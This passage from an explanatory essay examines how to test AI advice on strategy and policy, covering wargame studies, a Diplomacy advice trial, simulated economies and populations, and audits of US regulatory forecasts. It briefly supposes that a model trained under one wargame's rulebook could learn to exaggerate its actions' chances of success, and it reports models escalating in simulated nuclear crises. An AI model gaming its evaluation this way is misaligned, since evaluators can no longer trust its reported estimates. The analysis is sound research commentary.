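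The teams could choose from 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 13 of the actions, and GPT-4 showed none for eight. This is limited evidence of agreement, because a comparison with 21 human teams can miss fairly large differences.

The simulated discussions were also poor. The simulated experts hardly ever disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. The president's list ranked protecting American lives above avoiding escalation, so the model may have been following its instructions.

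The game couldn't have shown whose advice was better, even if the models had matched the experts perfectly. The researchers randomly varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon, the crew's training and China's attitude, but not the advice. Whatever a team recommended in the first move, the president used the weapon, which killed Chinese militia members. China never responded to the team's choice.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with MBA students in simulated crises in the Middle East, the Arctic and East Asia, and a simulated wildfire in the United States. In the first round, the models chose the same option as the students in 25% to 54% of decisions. In the second round, which the wildfire simulation didn't have, they did so in only 16% to 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students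 17% to 33% of the time.

Solopova and colleagues point out that agreement with people is not a measure of quality. It is also hard to say how much agreement to expect, because nobody knows how often two groups of students given the same role would have agreed with each other. The 22 roles had three choices each to make, and there were 63 first-round decisions in total, so each role had roughly one group.

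### Advice in a game of Diplomacy

The experiment that comes closest to testing advice uses the board game *Diplomacy*, in which seven powers compete for territory in Europe and players negotiate before revealing their moves simultaneously. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) gave players advice from CICERO, an AI system built to play the game. Every turn, the researchers randomly assigned each player to receive suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, both or neither, then measured how many points the player gained or lost that turn.

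Over 12 games with 41 players, those who received both suggested moves and suggested messages gained the most, and those who received no advice did slightly worse than average. Receiving only suggested messages was associated with worse results. Novices accepted about a third of the suggested moves and experienced players only 6%. Gu and colleagues argue that advice can help even when players don't follow it, because it informs their own plans.

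Because a lottery assigned the advice and the opponents were free to respond, this experiment comes much closer to evaluating advice than those on nuclear crises. It still has some weaknesses:

- A player who saw good advice last turn may still be using it this turn, which blurs the comparison between turns with and without advice.
- One player's gains usually come at another's expense, as with the neighbouring food stalls in Kenya.
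- Points gained in one turn may be a poor guide to the final result. Seizing a city from an ally scores well immediately but may cost the player the game.
- CICERO also played in the games and won eight of the 12. Players were therefore getting advice from the same system as their strongest opponent, which might help them anticipate its moves but would be no help against anyone else.

Unlike the game *Diplomacy*, a real crisis has no agreed rules for who is winning. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) calls it a challenge to transfer AI's success in competitive games to military operations.

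### From the game to the world

Suppose an AI system recommends sanctions and they beat talks in a wargame. Three premises connect this result to the real decision:

1. The simulated opponent reacts as the real one would.
2. The ranking of the options in the game carries over to the world.
3. The advice was not fitted to the rules of the game.

#### Does the opponent react realistically?

Panda and Reddie think that treating games between language models as wargames is a category error. They see a wargame as a way of studying human judgement under pressure, whereas models playing one another produce evidence about models. They also suggest that a model may be more aggressive than the leaders it represents, and so a misleading opponent, because of the texts it was trained on. The classic texts on nuclear strategy contain much more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and governments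 exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons.

Payne's games show how this could distort a test of advice. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, but never made one. Advice to offer talks in the hope of a small concession would have failed every time, however sensible it might be in reality. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. If real leaders are more afraid of nuclear war, a test based on these opponents will underestimate how often threats work.

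*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay's article for the British defence institute RUSI, partly answers this criticism, though it responds to the research at Payne's university and doesn't mention Panda and Reddie. Keay gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then runs hundreds of simulations. In these, a side tends to use nuclear weapons first when it is about to lose a conventional campaign, well before the state itself is in danger. Keay reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people.

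This suggests that a well-briefed model can behave more like human players. But the model had read lessons from human wargames, and the same researcher designed both sets of exercises, so the agreement is less impressive than agreement between independent studies. Human players are also imperfect substitutes for real leaders, since an American analyst playing the Chinese leadership can only guess what Beijing would do. According to the RUSI article, the purpose of the simulations is to map possible paths, not to predict, which is a more modest aim than deciding between two options. A simulated path can alert a cabinet to a risk in the recommended option even if nobody knows how likely it is.

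#### Does the ranking carry over?

Even with a perfectly realistic opponent, an umpire has to decide what each move achieves. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, takes up the wargaming researcher Stephen Downes-Martin's argument that the umpire is the dominant player. To see how much depends on the umpire, Epstein had AI umpires rule again on 378 actions from nine games, keeping every dice roll the same.

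When umpires started from a difficulty set by the rulebook and could adjust it, the same umpire changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes on a second run. When umpires set the difficulty themselves, they changed 14% to 16%. Replacing one company's model with another's added only about three percentage points, and that increase is uncertain because there were only nine games.

A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight because the reversals went in both directions. The overall success rate therefore doesn't show how many outcomes changed. An evaluator comparing sanctions with talks needs to know which one succeeded, so the reversals matter far more than the total.

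Epstein measured only how consistent the rulings were. More runs would average out an umpire's inconsistency, but they wouldn't correct an umpire who consistently overrates sanctions. The players also followed a fixed script, so the experiment can't show how a changed ruling would have affected the rest of the game. Epstein is affiliated with the project whose exercise he tested.

Games also leave things out, which can favour one option. In Rivera's simulations, for example, actions took effect without delay. If sanctions take two years to work and talks take six months, a game without delays makes sanctions look better than they are. Designers can check for this by varying the delay and seeing whether the ranking of the options changes.

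#### Was the advice fitted to the rules?

Epstein's rulebook sets an action's difficulty partly from the player's own estimate of its chances. If a player claims a 60% chance and lists as many arguments for the action as against it, the action succeeds on a roll of 9 or more with a 20-sided die, which happens 60% of the time. If the player instead claims 90% and lists three more arguments for the action than against it, the same action succeeds on any roll but a 1, or 95% of the time. A model trained to win under these rules could learn to exaggerate its actions' chances of success.

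An umpire with more discretion might recognize the exaggeration, but a model could then learn what that umpire finds convincing. Training against a single opponent carries a similar risk. In Payne's open-ended games, Claude won all three of its matches against GPT-5.2 by escalating further than GPT-5.2 would. A developer who rewarded those wins would reinforce an approach that lost all three matches against GPT-5.2 when there was a deadline.

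Organisers can also fit the rules to the plan they are testing. In 2002 the American military held a huge exercise, Millennium Challenge, partly to try out new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. He used motorcycle couriers to avoid electronic eavesdropping, then launched a surprise attack with missiles and small boats that sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers restored the fleet and restricted what his forces could do. Van Riper stepped down as commander in protest, and the American side won.

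Restarting the exercise was defensible for training, because thousands of participating troops still had other things to practise. But the first result was the most informative test of the plan. The later victory was weak evidence because the opponent was no longer free to do his best. The organisers could have continued the training and still reported the first result as the outcome of the test.

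### How a proper test of advice would run

A trial could meet many of these objections as follows:

1. The designers fix the scenario, the rules and the measure of success in advance, and don't show the rules to the adviser's developer.
2. The AI system and a group of human planners read the same brief, and each seals a recommendation. An editor puts both into the same format.
3. A lottery gives each team the AI system's recommendation, the human planners' recommendation or none.
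4. A second lottery assigns each team an opponent. The opponents include several AI models, none of them the adviser's own, and human experts if the budget allows.
5. Umpires rule on written orders without knowing which advice a team received. Other umpires rule again on a sample of the orders, to measure how consistent the rulings are.
6. The researchers publish the results for each opponent separately, including any games that they stopped or restarted.

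Giving the AI's advice to some teams and not others would show whether having it helps. In a game, organisers can also order some teams to impose sanctions and others to open talks, which would be unacceptable in real life. The difference in results would be an estimate of *G(a) − G(b)* that isn't complicated by teams ignoring the advice. Grading the teams' written plans against a rubric would be cheaper, but it wouldn't test the plans against an opponent.

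The reason for using several opponents is that the best option may depend on the opponent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 teams try each option against each of three opponents:

| Opponent | Sanctions succeed | Talks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in under pressure | 80 | 50 |
| Waits to see what happens | 55 | 50 |
| Retaliates | 20 | 50 |

Sanctions succeed slightly more often overall, about 52% of the time compared with 50%. But if the researchers had included a second opponent that retaliates, sanctions would have succeeded only 44% of the time, so the average depends on which opponents they chose. The results for each opponent are more useful to a cabinet, because the intelligence services may have evidence about which opponent the neighbour's leaders most resemble.

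Such a trial would need many teams. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 50% to 65%, at the usual 5% level, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35)/0.15² ≈ 166

The trial would need about 1,660 people, in two groups of about 166 five-person teams, compared with 107 people in Lamparth's experiment. If the umpires got one final result in ten wrong at random, the recorded difference would shrink from 15 percentage points to 12, and each group would need about 264 teams. Language models could play all the teams at much lower cost, but the trial would then show how the advice works when a model carries it out. Such games would still be a sensible way to find faults in the design before recruiting people.

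There appear to be no published trials of this kind for advice on strategy or policy, although armed forces may have run some privately. The *Diplomacy* experiment used random assignment and opponents who were free to choose their own moves, but its advice was about a board game. Military staff colleges may be best placed to run a trial on strategy or policy. A college that repeats an exercise with each new class could give AI advice to a random half of the teams each year and combine the results, as long as it kept the scenario and rules the same.

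## Simulated economies and simulated populations

A few people can play the leaders in a crisis, but how well a tax or benefit works depends on how millions of people respond to it. Researchers study such policies with *agent-based models*, computer programs that simulate many individuals, called agents, whose choices together produce the overall result. Programmers used to write the agents' rules by hand. Researchers can now also give a language model descriptions of many different people and have it answer as each of them, creating a *simulated population*.

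A government comparing two taxes can start the same artificial economy twice, with the same agents and the same random events, and change only the tax. As in a wargame, an evaluator then sees the simulated results of both options, *S(a)* and *S(b)*. The simulation is easy to repeat, so the evaluator can also compare thousands of taxes that no government would try. The difficulty is knowing whether *S(a)* − *S(b)* resembles *Y(a)* − *Y(b)*, the difference in the real world.

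### A tax planner trained in an artificial economy

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built a system that searches for a good tax by simulation. The journal *Science Advances* published the work in 2022. The system works as follows:

1. Four or ten agents move around a map, collect resources, trade and build houses. The more skilled ones earn more for the same work.
2. Each agent tries to maximise its *utility*, (*C*^(1−*η*) − 1)/(1 − *η*) − *L*. Here *C* is the money it has, *L* is the labour it has done, and *η* is a positive number that sets how quickly extra money loses its value.
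3. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket. The program shares the revenue equally among the agents.
4. The agents and the planner are neural networks that learn by trial and error over many runs. Agents learn whatever raises their own utility, and the planner learns whatever raises a measure of social welfare.

This two-level learning is unstable because each change in the tax changes the agents' best behaviour, and as they adapt, the best tax changes too. The researchers therefore phased in the cost of labour and then the taxes, which they kept highly random at first so that the agents experienced many different rates before the planner began to optimise.

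As a check, the researchers ran a one-step economy for which a theoretical formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best tax rates. The planner learned almost the same rates. In one four-agent version of the larger economy, the planner's taxes beat those from Saez's formula by 8% on one measure of welfare and 12% on another.

The 8% is a gain in the average utility of four neural networks, weighted toward low earners. The 12% is a gain in equality multiplied by productivity, and that product can rise while the economy shrinks. For example, if a tax raised equality from 0.5 to 0.7 and cut output from 1,000 to 800, the product would rise 12%, from 500 to 560, but people who care mostly about output would reject the tax.

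Salesforce, the software company where most of the researchers worked, called the results a "solid indication that AI-designed policies are more effective than traditional economic methods". That goes well beyond the evidence. Saez's formula assumes a one-step economy, so it isn't surprising that the formula did worse in one that runs for ten years. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), declines to endorse its simulated policies for actual policymaking.

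### When behaviour changes with the policy

To simulate a new policy, researchers have to assume how people will react to it, and they often base that assumption on records from the old policy. The economist Robert Lucas objected that people adjust to the rules they live under, so a pattern recorded under one policy may disappear under the next. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

Suppose a country taxes all income at 30%. A freelance architect earns 140,000 one year and 60,000 the next, and she sends each invoice as soon as she finishes the work because the timing makes no difference to her tax. The government considers charging 50% on any income above 100,000 a year. A simulation fitted to the old records would assume she earns the same amounts again and predict 8,000 in extra revenue (20% of 40,000). But under the new tax she can hold back 40,000 of invoices until January, report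 100,000 in each year and pay nothing extra. More records from the old system wouldn't have revealed this, because nobody had a tax reason to delay invoices.

Zheng and colleagues argue that their system escapes the critique because the agents learn new behaviour under each tax. This is an advantage over a model fitted to old records, and the agents did find ways to lower their tax bills. But they can adapt only through the actions and preferences that the designers gave them, so they cannot delay an invoice if the program has no invoices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the system's ranking of taxes depends on the measure of welfare and on people having no responses outside the modelled actions. Real taxpayers can hire an accountant, move abroad or vote the government out.

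### Populations made from language models

Language models can draw on a much wider range of human behaviour than houses and trades. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 real American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to imitate that person in surveys and experiments. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the original simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

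That figure is less impressive than it sounds. In a revised version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers when asked again. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% of the participants' own rate. Simulations based only on age, race and similar facts did barely better, at 60.4%. Those based on both interviews and earlier survey answers did clearly better, at 72.8%.

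*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested whether simulated populations respond to a change as people do. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 answer as Americans who had seen one version or another of the material. The predicted effect was the difference in simulated answers between versions. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

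*Nature* published an expanded version in 2026 as *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. The correlation stayed high for experiments that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so it was not merely due to published results in that data.

### Right about the present, wrong about the policy

A simulation can be accurate in three different ways:

- It matches averages if the simulated people behave as real people do now.
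- It matches responses if a change of policy alters their behaviour by the right amount, so that *S(a)* − *S(b)* equals *Y(a)* − *Y(b)*.
- It ranks policies correctly if the option that does better in the simulation would also do better in the world, even if the size of the difference is wrong.

Matching averages doesn't guarantee either of the other two. Suppose 40 of every 100 workers save for retirement and a government wants more workers to save. It can enrol everyone automatically and let them opt out, or it can add money to whatever they save. Of the 60 who don't save, 30 have never got round to it. They would stay enrolled but never fill in a form to claim the extra money. Another 10 would save only if they got the extra money, and 20 can't afford to save.

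A simulation might reproduce the 40 savers exactly but treat the 30 procrastinators as people who have worked out that saving doesn't pay. The simulated procrastinators would then opt out of automatic enrolment but sign up for the extra money.

| | Savers now | With automatic enrolment | With extra money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real workers | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Simulated workers | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The simulation matches present conditions perfectly but leads to the wrong policy recommendation. Such errors are plausible. Park and colleagues found that, in games played for money, simulated people came closer than real participants to making the choices that would earn them the most, and the long interviews didn't fix this. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate participants in two experiments comparing opt-in and opt-out policies, one for organ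 donation and the other for green energy, and reports substantial bias in the estimated effects for both.

Simulations also tend to exaggerate effects. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes in a commentary on the *Nature* study that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice the real ones. In the five experiments Park and colleagues ran, the simulations based on interviews and surveys typically exaggerated effects almost fivefold, although they ranked the five effects fairly well.

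If a simulation exaggerates every policy's effect by the same factor, the ranking of the policies by effect stays the same, but a policy may wrongly appear better than doing nothing. For example, a leaflet that costs 3 per household and brings a benefit of 2 isn't worth sending, but it looks worthwhile if the simulation doubles the benefit to 4.

A high correlation across 70 experiments on different subjects is also weak evidence of skill at choosing between closely matched options. *Megastudies*, large experiments that test many ways of achieving the same goal, test that skill more directly. In 15 of them, the correlation was lower, though comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

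### What newer tests leave unchecked

In a study of news on social media, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts. They compared several ways of getting users to engage with verified news:

| Change to the feed | News as a share of users' actions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
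| Two news posts added | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 12.0% |
| Two added, shown as if celebrities had posted them | 15.0% |
| Two added, placed near the top | 40.8% |

The researchers compared the results for adding posts with an experiment on people. The effects went in the same direction and were similar in size relative to the amount of news added, although the human study measured watching news rather than liking or sharing it. They did not make this comparison for placing posts near the top, which won by a wide margin. People pay more attention to the top of a feed, so the effect is probably in the right direction. But the language model receives all 40 posts at once, while a person scrolls and stops, so there is little reason to trust the 40.8% figure. Li and colleagues present the method as a way to choose what to test on people next, which is a reasonable use.

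Many simulations haven't had even this much testing. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 studies relied mainly on whether people or language models found the simulation believable. Believability is weak evidence about an untried policy. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes models that have much of the knowledge people have about society but still fail to reproduce experimental effects.

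*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) suggests checking that simulated people respond sensibly, for example by complying more when a policy is stricter. This check would catch gross errors, but it would also reject a simulation that correctly showed a strict rule backfiring. An evaluator who keeps only simulations that behave as expected will end up with ones that confirm their existing beliefs.

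### Forecasting changes to a fact-checking platform

*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts against real policy changes. Users of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, can attach corrections to misleading posts. The paper covers five changes to this scheme between 2023 and 2025, such as paying users for approved corrections. For each change, forecasters predicted whether four measures, including the number of corrections submitted, would rise, fall or stay about the same, first over the initial two weeks and then over days 29 to 90. This made 40 questions in total.

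| Forecaster | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.7% |
| 12 people familiar with the scheme (average) | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 39.2% |

Always answering "rise" would have scored 40%.

The language models also helped to set up an agent-based model of the scheme's contributors, which forecast daily activity. The researchers fitted it to the first 10 or 30 days after each change, but its forecasts barely tracked later activity. For each combination of language model and measure, the average correlation between forecast and actual daily activity was between −0.10 and 0.16. The forecasts were smooth curves that missed the peaks and reversals. Predicting daily movements is harder than predicting a direction, so this doesn't show that the agent-based model would have done worse than the language models on the 40 questions.

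The answer key is an estimate, because nobody observed what would have happened on Weibo without the changes. Fan and colleagues estimated this with a statistical model of earlier activity, and labelled any difference within 20% "stable". Suppose users submitted 130 corrections a day after a change. If the model's estimate without the change is 100, the right answer is "rise". If the estimate is 115, the difference is 13% and the right answer is "stable", even though users submitted the same number of corrections. A forecaster who extends past trends as the model does may also get credit for making the same mistakes. The researchers don't claim that the policies caused the differences.

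GPT-6 Astra's lead over people is also less solid than it looks from 40 questions, since 13 of the 16 rises in the answer key come from just two of the five changes. The model may have read about the results during training, and the human forecasters may have remembered them.

### How a search exploits a simulator's errors

An evaluator whose simulator values most policies correctly can still pick a harmful one if there are enough candidates. Suppose the simulator is right about 99% of possible tax schedules, none of which gains more than 5. The other 1% contain a loophole that the simulator doesn't model, so they appear to gain 12 but would actually lose 8. If the candidates include any of these schedules, the evaluator will choose one of them, because they have the highest simulated gain. When *n* schedules are chosen at random, the probability that at least one has the loophole is 1 −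 0.99ⁿ, which is 2% for two schedules, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. Zheng and colleagues say that their method compares billions of designs.

Ordinary random errors have a milder effect. Suppose that policies' true values and the simulator's errors are unrelated, and that both follow normal distributions centred on zero, with variances *v* and *e*. A policy with a simulated score of *s* is then really worth, on average,

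*s* × *v*/(*v* + *e*)

If the errors vary as much as the true values, the winning policy is worth only half its score on average. It may still be a good choice, but a government that relies on the score will expect too much from it.

Training an AI adviser on simulated results is the same kind of search. An adviser trained on the simulated workers above, for example, would learn to recommend extra money over automatic enrolment. *PolicySim* (2026) uses this approach to train a policy for intervening on social media, with users simulated by Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. It also checks whether those users behave realistically. But users who behave realistically under the platform's existing rules may not respond realistically to the interventions the policy learns to make.

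### Testing the winner

Running several simulators helps if they make different mistakes. The tax with the loophole might gain 12 in a simulator that omits the loophole and lose 8 in one that includes it, so an evaluator who ranks policies by their worst result would reject it. But simulators built on different language models may share errors. Exaggerated effects appeared with both GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.5.

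Developers can also fit a simulator to some real experiments and test it on others. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained two models on data from past experiments. The models' predictions were 12% to 13% closer to the spread of people's answers than GPT-4o's were. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Pathbreaking paper on AI simulations of human behavior* (2025) describes agents based on people's choices in a few games. On average, these agents predicted play in 1,500 other games better than game theory did.

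These results suggest that simulators can learn something general about behaviour. But *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that trained agents may do badly in conditions unlike their training data, and an untried policy often creates such conditions. The most valuable real experiment is therefore a test of the policy that won the search, since it probably won partly because of the simulator's errors.

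An evaluator should also report how far the result depends on doubtful assumptions. *AI Agents Alone* warns that small choices, such as how a prompt describes a person or how much an agent remembers, can dominate the outcome, so the evaluator should vary these too. In the retirement example, the doubtful assumption is how many of the 30 are procrastinators. If *k* of them are and the rest would save only for the extra money, automatic enrolment produces 40 + *k* savers and extra money produces 80 − *k*, so automatic enrolment is better if *k* exceeds 20. The government could estimate *k* by automatically enrolling the staff of one department and counting how many stay in.

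## Comparing official policy forecasts with what happened

Once a government has adopted a policy, researchers can compare officials' estimates of its effects from before it began (*ex ante* estimates) with later estimates of what it actually did (*ex post* estimates). Much of this research concerns American regulations. Since 1981, presidents have required federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of proposed rules, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the results. If an agency has an AI system write these estimates, researchers can check them in the same way.

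### Why the later figure is also an estimate

A regulation's cost is the difference between what firms spend with it and what they would spend without it. Officials have to predict both amounts before the regulation takes effect. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) point out in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* that researchers who look back can observe only what firms spent with the regulation, so the ex post cost is still partly hypothetical.

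Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials expect a rule to make 100 factories install filters. Each filter costs 1 million and removes 10 tonnes of soot a year, so the predicted cost is 100 million. Researchers later put the cost at 60 million, which could have happened in several ways:

| | Factories that install filters because of the rule | Cost per filter | Total cost | Tonnes removed because of the rule |
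|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 100 | 1 million | 100 million | 1,000 |
| Firms invent a cheaper filter | 100 | 0.6 million | 60 million | 1,000 |
| 40 firms ignore the rule | 60 | 1 million | 60 million | 600 |
| 40 firms would have installed filters anyway | 60 | 1 million | 60 million | 600 |

If firms invented a cheaper filter, the public got the promised improvement for less money. If 40 firms ignored the rule, the air is dirtier than officials promised. If 40 firms would have installed filters without the rule, the air is as clean as promised, but the rule caused only 60% of the improvement. In that third case, firms spent 100 million on filters, and the researchers arrive at 60 million only if they correctly guess what those 40 firms would have done. An AI system rewarded for predicting the total cost would get full marks for "60 million" in all three cases, even if it predicted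 a cheaper filter and firms in fact ignored the rule.

Whether a forecast was too high or too low can also depend on the measure. In an example from Harrington and colleagues, officials expect 100 plants to spend $200,000 each and cut 7,500 units of pollution. Instead, 200 plants spend $100,000 each and cut 5,000 units. Officials overestimated the cost per plant, underestimated the cost per unit of pollution cut, and got the total cost of $20 million right.

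### What the main audits found

The published version of that work, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers 28 rules. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated the total cost of three. The 1999 version covers 25 rules but gives a fuller breakdown. It generally counts an estimate as accurate if the later figure is within 25% of it.

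OMB's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) applies the same 25% margin to 47 federal rules from 1975 to 1996. Unlike Harrington and colleagues' study, it also covers benefits, which OMB usually measured in physical terms, such as lives saved or tons of pollution prevented. Fifteen of the rules appear in both audits, so the two aren't independent.

A later project at Resources for the Future, the research institute where Harrington and his co-authors worked, made 34 comparisons of forecasts with outcomes across 24 environmental regulations. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) reports that the forecasts had a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* gives the project's figures for benefits.

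| Audit | What officials estimated | Too high | Too low | Accurate | Not determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 version | Total cost | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| | Cost per unit | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| | Pollution reduction | 9 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| OMB | Cost | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| | Benefits | 19 | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| Resources for the Future | Benefits | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

OMB's figures make the benefit estimates look more accurate than they were. Twelve of the 18 estimates counted as accurate are for pesticide bans, where OMB treats the predicted reduction as accurate by definition. Excluding the 13 pesticide cases leaves 26 rules for which OMB had a figure, and agencies overestimated the benefits of 18 of them. The slight tendency to overestimate costs comes entirely from the Energy Department's rules on household appliances, whose prices fell faster than expected.

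A forecast of a rule's total cost can be too high even when its estimate of the unit cost is about right. Harrington and colleagues found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them. The agencies' forecasts of total cost were often too high because the rules achieved less than expected. For example, if 40 of 100 factories ignore a rule, a forecast that assumed they would all comply will overestimate the total cost, even if it was right about the cost per factory.

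Reviews have classified OSHA's forecast for its 1970s coke oven standard differently. Firms spent far less than OSHA had forecast, mainly because many didn't fully comply, so Harrington and colleagues treat it as a case of lower total spending. OMB lists the rule's cost as underestimated because the required engineering controls proved unworkable and full compliance would have cost more than OSHA thought. Both descriptions are reasonable, but models trained on the two sets of labels would learn opposite lessons.

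### Why the forecasts were wrong

Innovation explains some of the errors in unit costs. Forecasters assumed that equipment for removing sulphur dioxide from power-station smoke would catch 80–85% of the gas, but it typically caught about 95%. Harrington and colleagues found that regulators consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, which let firms profit from finding cheaper methods. In reappraising its mercury pollution rule, EPA also stressed letting firms choose how to comply, and Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) says this flexibility may generally lower costs.

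Cost estimates can also be too high because agencies sometimes estimate the highest plausible cost instead of the most likely one, and may soften a rule just before issuing it without updating the estimate. Industry has a strong reason to object to a cost estimate that is too low, but little reason to object to one that is too high. For benefits, OMB suggests that organisations tend to produce information that favours their own plans.

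Costs can also turn out much higher than expected. EPA's biofuel rule requires fuel suppliers to hold tradable credits. Researchers used the prices of these credits as an upper limit on the rule's effect on fuel prices. In 2013 the credit prices exceeded EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400%. Morgenstern reports that the researchers blamed delays in developing advanced biofuels and the difficulty of predicting fuel prices and demand.

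EPA has since examined its own cost estimates more closely. *Retrospective cost analyses of EPA regulations* (Kopits, McGartland and colleagues, 2014) describes four case studies that applied one framework to five regulations. The researchers had little cost data, and EPA (2014) describes the difficulty of separating what firms spent because of a rule from their other spending. Five regulations are too few to give a useful error rate, but the studies can show where particular estimates went wrong.

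In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) took the same approach to 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. Two of the three reviewers worked at EPA. For nearly 70% of the rules, the way firms complied differed substantially from what EPA had expected. Only a few of the studies gave evidence on a rule's total cost, so we can't tell from the review how often EPA's totals were too high. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan the later study, including the data it will need, when they adopt the rule.

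### Rules that never reach an audit

OMB's 47 rules make up less than 10% of the major rules that agencies issued in those years, and OMB doesn't know why earlier researchers picked them. Rules based on economic incentives are a tiny fraction of regulation but accounted for eight of the 25 in the 1999 audit. Harrington and colleagues suggest that such rules are easier to study and that economists are especially interested in them. Regulators overestimated costs for seven of those eight, so the audit probably exaggerates how often they overestimate costs in general. Resources for the Future tried to avoid such selection by auditing whole classes of rules, but data problems forced it to choose among researchers' proposals instead.

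A larger problem is that nobody can measure the effects of a rule that the government rejected or withdrew. Suppose an agency considers 100 rules, each of which would cost 100 and bring benefits of 100. It estimates the benefits at 120 for half of them and 80 for the other half, so its estimates are right on average. It adopts the 50 rules whose estimated benefits exceed their costs. Auditors then find that the agency overestimated the benefits of every rule they can measure, because the 50 rules whose benefits it underestimated never took effect.

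If the agency then cuts all its future estimates by a sixth, estimates of 120 become 100, which is correct, but estimates of 80 become 67, which is even further from the truth. A correction based on adopted rules may therefore be wrong for proposals that look bad at first, including those the agency should perhaps reconsider.

In one case, auditors could see what happened without the rule. OSHA predicted that an ergonomics rule would, after ten years, reduce the annual number of muscle and joint disorders among workers from 647,344 to 517,344. Congress repealed the rule in 2001 before it took effect, and by 2003 the number had fallen to 435,180. If the counts are comparable, they show that OSHA was too pessimistic about what would happen without the rule. OMB says the drop also strongly suggests that the rule would have been counterproductive, but the counts don't show that, because with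 the rule the number might have fallen to 400,000 or only to 450,000.

### Policy studies as an answer key for AI

Evaluators can also use ex post studies to test an AI system's judgement. The best studies credibly estimate what would have happened without the policy, using either a randomised trial or a comparison of similar places. In a *difference-in-differences* study, researchers might find that employment grew by 1% in a region that raised its minimum wage and by 3% in a neighbouring region that didn't. They would estimate that the policy reduced employment growth by 2 percentage points, assuming that employment would otherwise have grown equally in both regions. An evaluator can ask the AI system what would have happened without the policy, then compare its answer with the published result.

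*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested AI models on findings about 40 policies and other events that economists and social scientists had studied. It classed 13 of the findings as obvious, 6 as ambiguous and 21 as counterintuitive. One counterintuitive finding was that fining parents who collected their children late from day care made lateness more common. Four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, giving 8,000 answers.

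Twenty-six of the questions asked whether something would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. The models got 69.3% of these right, and did about as well on counterintuitive findings (69%) as on obvious ones (68.2%). The wording of the prompt made a large difference:

| Prompt | Correct, all 26 questions | Correct, counterintuitive findings only |
|---|---|---|
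| Plain question | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Think step by step | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| List mechanisms and confounders in a set format | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Some analysts say the policy had no effect | 34.2% | 41.6% |

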